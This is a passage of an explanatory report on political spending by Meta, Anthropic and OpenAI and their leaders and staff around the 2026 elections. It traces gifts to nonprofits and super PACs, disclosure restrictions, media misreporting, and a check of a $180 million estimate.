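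Outside California, Meta focused first on Republican candidates in Texas, where it is building three AI data centres, and on at least four races for the Illinois legislature. Forge the Future Project and Making Our Tomorrow each told the IRS that they work on state and local elections, although Common Dreams described the races in both states as congressional.

### Meta's defence and its critics

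Meta told CalMatters that it wanted to elect Californians of any party who "support and defend the American tech industry". Industry representatives told Johnson and Kimelman that technology companies were standing up for themselves like any other interest group. Critics in the same article called the spending an attempt to buy the legislature.

Catherine Bracy, the founder of TechEquity, a nonprofit that supports AI regulation, told CalMatters that legislators who see a large political fund worry that it will be used against them in a future election, even if nobody has spent money against them yet. If she is right, Meta's money would influence how some legislators vote, including some whose races it was never spent on.

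Besides its election spending in California, Meta spent at least $4.6 million on lobbying state officials in 2025, far more than in any earlier year, and gave $1.2 million to nonprofits at the request of officials, including Governor Gavin Newsom. A spokesperson for Newsom said that such gifts don't influence state decisions. AI and cryptocurrency companies together spent $39 million on California politics that year, which campaign consultant Jim Ross called "a lot of money" but "not a huge amount" for statewide politics.

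## Anthropic and OpenAI: company money and personal money

Anthropic gave $40 million to a political nonprofit before the 2026 elections. OpenAI says it gave nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, but its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $50 million to super PACs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
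| Company | $40 million to the nonprofit Public First Action, not for use in candidates' elections | Nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, by its own account |
| Leaders (largest gifts) | $1 million from Amodei to Public First PAC | $25 million from the Brockmans to Leading the Future and $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports Trump |
| Other staff | About $2.4 million to Public First's super PACs | Over $200,000 given or promised to the Guardrails Alliance, a rival of Leading the Future, and $5,000 to Public First PAC |
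| Employee-funded PAC | AnthroPAC | None |

### What Anthropic wanted

Anthropic (2026) announced its first $20 million on 12 February. It said Public First Action would educate the public about AI and work with politicians of any party who shared four priorities:

- transparency rules for AI developers
- a federal framework for AI, with no pre-emption of state laws unless Congress passed stronger safeguards
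- export controls on AI chips
- rules aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks

When Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million on 21 July, it argued that its models had improved so quickly that transparency was no longer enough. It said governments should be able to check companies' safety claims, fine the companies, and block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe.

Critics suspect a commercial motive. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic in 2025 of "regulatory capture", or seeking rules that suit itself, according to Gold's CNN article *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*. Anthropic responds that the policies would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models.

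### How the first gift was reported

In July Anthropic also said that Public First Action could not use either gift to help or hurt a candidate in a federal, state or local race. Its February announcement did not mention this restriction.

That announcement didn't say the money would back candidates, either. But it said that "vast resources" had gone to political organisations on the other side and that Public First Action was "working to fill that gap". Readers could easily take this as a plan to match Leading the Future's election spending.

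Reuters reported that Anthropic would "spend $20 million to back U.S. political candidates" and attributed this to the company's statement, which doesn't include it. The headline of Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) contained the same error, although the article's first sentence correctly described a gift to a group that backs candidates. Gold called Public First Action a super PAC. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* more accurately described it as an advocacy group with ties to super PACs.

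Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed the restriction in April. Anthropic disclosed it only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. The ban may explain the restriction, but Anthropic's explanation was that it had given the money for public education and to promote safe AI. Transformer has raised a similar question about Perplexity, which it describes as a government contractor that gave to Leading the Future through a technically separate entity.

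Anthropic also changed its wording. In April it said the restriction covered "federal elections", and in July it added state and local ones. Reuters had reported that Public First Action was backing Marsha Blackburn, a candidate for governor of Tennessee, whose race falls under only the July wording.

Even the broader version still allows ads that name politicians. Public First Action ran one saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and urging viewers to call him about AI safeguards. The ad didn't tell anyone how to vote, so it may not count as political activity under tax rules. The group has also registered with the FEC to report broadcast ads that mention a candidate shortly before a vote, according to the FEC's *Public First Action Inc*.

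### From the nonprofit to the super PACs

Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First Action, which funds three super PACs. Koltai found from FEC filings that it had given them $24.3 million in all: $1 million to the bipartisan Public First PAC; $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats; and $7.9 million to Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans.

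Adding up every payment between the four groups gives $28.6 million, which is too high because it includes $4.3 million that Public First PAC passed on. Of that, $4 million went to Jobs and Democracy and $300,000 to Defending Our Values. Public First Action had given Public First PAC only $1 million, so at least $3.3 million of the money passed on came from individual donors.

The $28.6 million is coincidentally close to the total that all outside donors gave the three super PACs. According to Transformer's donor lists, the nonprofit gave $24.3 million, and individuals and a few other groups gave about $4.3 million.

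The nonprofit's $1 million is also easy to miss because Public First PAC's July filing lists it on line 17, "other federal receipts", which is usually used for bank interest. The PAC's total for contributions therefore doesn't include it.

Besides funding its own super PACs, Public First Action gave $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC that spent the same amount on ads supporting Manny Rutinel and attacking his opponent in a Colorado House primary. Neither group disclosed the arrangement before Rutinel won, according to Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC*. A spokesperson for Public First Action said Latino Victory Fund had chosen the ads. Including the $2 million, Public First Action gave at least $26.3 million to super PACs.

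### Was any of it Anthropic's?

Anthropic is Public First Action's only publicly known donor. If the nonprofit followed the restriction, the $26.3 million came from people or organisations it hasn't named. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* made this argument in the spring, when the transfers totalled $5.5 million.

The group's fundraising figures are consistent with that. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* reports that the group said on 30 June it had raised more than $80 million, and that, according to a person familiar with the matter, Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then. If both figures are right, other donors had given more than $60 million, which is more than enough to cover the transfers. But no filing confirms the $80 million, and only the group's internal accounts could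 show which donor's money went where.

Anthropic's gifts could still have helped the group's election work indirectly. Transformer argued that because people believed Anthropic was paying for campaigns, the group looked like a credible rival to Leading the Future and may have attracted other donors.

Under tax rules, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit may not make election work its primary activity, which lawyers typically take to mean that election spending must stay below half of the total. Money spent on public education raises that total, so Anthropic's gifts could in principle also have let the group spend more of its other donors' money on elections. The filings can't show whether this happened.

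Transformer also criticised the group for demanding transparency from AI companies while hiding its own donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at UC Berkeley who gave $500,000 directly to Public First PAC, replied that using a nonprofit in this way "seems pretty standard".

Carson told CNBC in July that the group would spend in 50 to 60 races by the end of the midterms, according to the article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. But by 1 December, its three super PACs had reported $26.4 million in independent expenditures for or against only 16 candidates, according to Transformer's pages for each committee, including *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026).

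### What Anthropic's leaders and staff gave

Amodei gave his $1 million to Public First PAC on 4 May. The donation was personal, and the PAC could spend it for or against candidates (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*, 2026).

Five other Anthropic employees gave the PAC $2,154,900 in June. The largest gift was $999,900 from Peter Lofgren, a researcher. Jan Leike, who leads the company's work on making AI systems behave as intended, gave the PAC $400,000 and each of the other two super PACs $100,000. Lofgren also gave $5,000 to Defending Our Values. Known gifts to the network from people at Anthropic, including Amodei, total $3.36 million.

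Between 8 and 11 June, four Anthropic employees and one from Google DeepMind gave Public First PAC $2.4 million. On 12 June the PAC sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy, which made $18.5 million in independent expenditures, $15 million of it in support of Alex Bores.

Citation Needed's *Public First* describes Public First PAC as "funded chiefly by the AI company Anthropic" and lists $3,154,900 under the company's name. The amount is correct, but all of it came from six people, not from Anthropic.

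Anthropic also has an employee-funded PAC, AnthroPAC, which registered with the FEC on 3 April. It planned to give to candidates of both parties, using voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year from each employee, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Staff also gave directly to candidates, including more than $160,000 to Rutinel's campaign.

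### What OpenAI said

On the day Anthropic announced its first gift, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told staff in a memo that OpenAI would not make similar donations. Lehane told Gold that the company was not giving to PACs or 501(c)(4) nonprofits because it wanted to keep control of its political spending. Donors to such groups normally let others choose the candidates and the ads.

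On 1 June 2026, OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, had no employee-funded PAC, and would be open about any change. It also said that it did not direct Leading the Future or have "visibility into their operations".

The June statement does not mention 501(c)(4) nonprofits, which the February policy had covered. Gifts to these nonprofits could stay secret. A spokesperson later said that OpenAI had given nothing to Build American AI, Leading the Future's 501(c)(4).

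In late September, Axios reported that OpenAI was among the backers of a new group, the American Infrastructure Alliance, which would work with local politicians to prevent bans on new data centres. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) says the group was due to start work in 2027. OpenAI's backing suggests that it is willing to work through outside groups, though this doesn't contradict the June statement.

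Koltai's 2 November article named the Brockmans, but not OpenAI, among Leading the Future's donors. If OpenAI gave to a super PAC in the last weeks of the campaign, the gift should appear in the report due on 3 December.

### The Brockmans' $50 million

The Brockmans gave $25 million to Leading the Future in September 2025, and Gold reported that they had given another $25 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC. Gold also wrote that Brockman and several of OpenAI's largest investors had donated more than $100 million to Leading the Future. The lead PAC had received about $75 million by then, so the $100 million figure probably includes pledges or counts some gifts twice.

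Leading the Future had said the couple would give it $50 million in total, but the second half, due in the first quarter of 2026, never came. Brockman told OpenAI staff in June that he had no plans to give more, but this became public only when the New York Times reported it on 30 September, according to Stan.

Brockman wrote to staff that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC kept reflecting on the company and had become a distraction. He had also said in May that he disagreed with some of its spending decisions. Drawing on internal messages, Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, attributed his backing down to pressure from staff.

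Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, which is not an election group. He gave the legal maximum to several Republican members of Congress in 2025. Tools for Humanity, a separate company that Altman also co-founded, gave MAGA Inc. $5 million in January 2025, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

### Was OpenAI a "corporate funder"?

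The main evidence against OpenAI's account comes from Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI. He told Transformer in May that four entities funded the project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later said that "the corporate funders all have a say", although they dealt directly with the two men who run Leading the Future. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* published the messages in June.

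Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliated group had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it.

Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. He also said that Leading the Future funded his group, and the Brockmans were among the super PAC's largest donors. Leading the Future's filings list no gift from OpenAI, which supports the company's denial, but only for the super PAC. Build American AI doesn't have to name its donors, so the filings can't show whether OpenAI gave to it.

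OpenAI acknowledges that Lehane was consulted when the super PAC was being set up but says he has no current role. Transformer reported that people in AI policy circles believe Lehane picked Josh Vlasto, one of the super PAC's two leaders, and neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked. Campaign finance filings would not show this kind of influence because it isn't a financial contribution.

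### OpenAI staff and the Guardrails Alliance

According to a Quartz report that Stan cites, some OpenAI staff pledged in July to give a combined sum of over $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC set up to oppose Leading the Future. Yildirim, citing WIRED, wrote that they had already donated it. The Guardrails Alliance's FEC receipts would show how much of the money it had received.

### Testing the $180 million estimate

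The Campaign Legal Center's September estimate, that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million, names OpenAI among the givers. One set of gifts comes very close to that total without counting any money twice:

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | $50 million |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $25 million |
| Perplexity | $100,000 |
| Meta, to its California and national groups | $65 million |
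| Anthropic | $40 million |
| **Total** | **$180.1 million** |

The match doesn't prove that the Center used this list, since other combinations could give a similar total. If the Center did use it, it can't have repeated the error in its May complaint, because counting Andreessen and Horowitz separately from their firm would bring the total to $230.1 million.

On this reading, OpenAI's $25 million share came from the Brockmans, and only the contributions in the first three rows, $75.1 million in total, went to federal super PACs.
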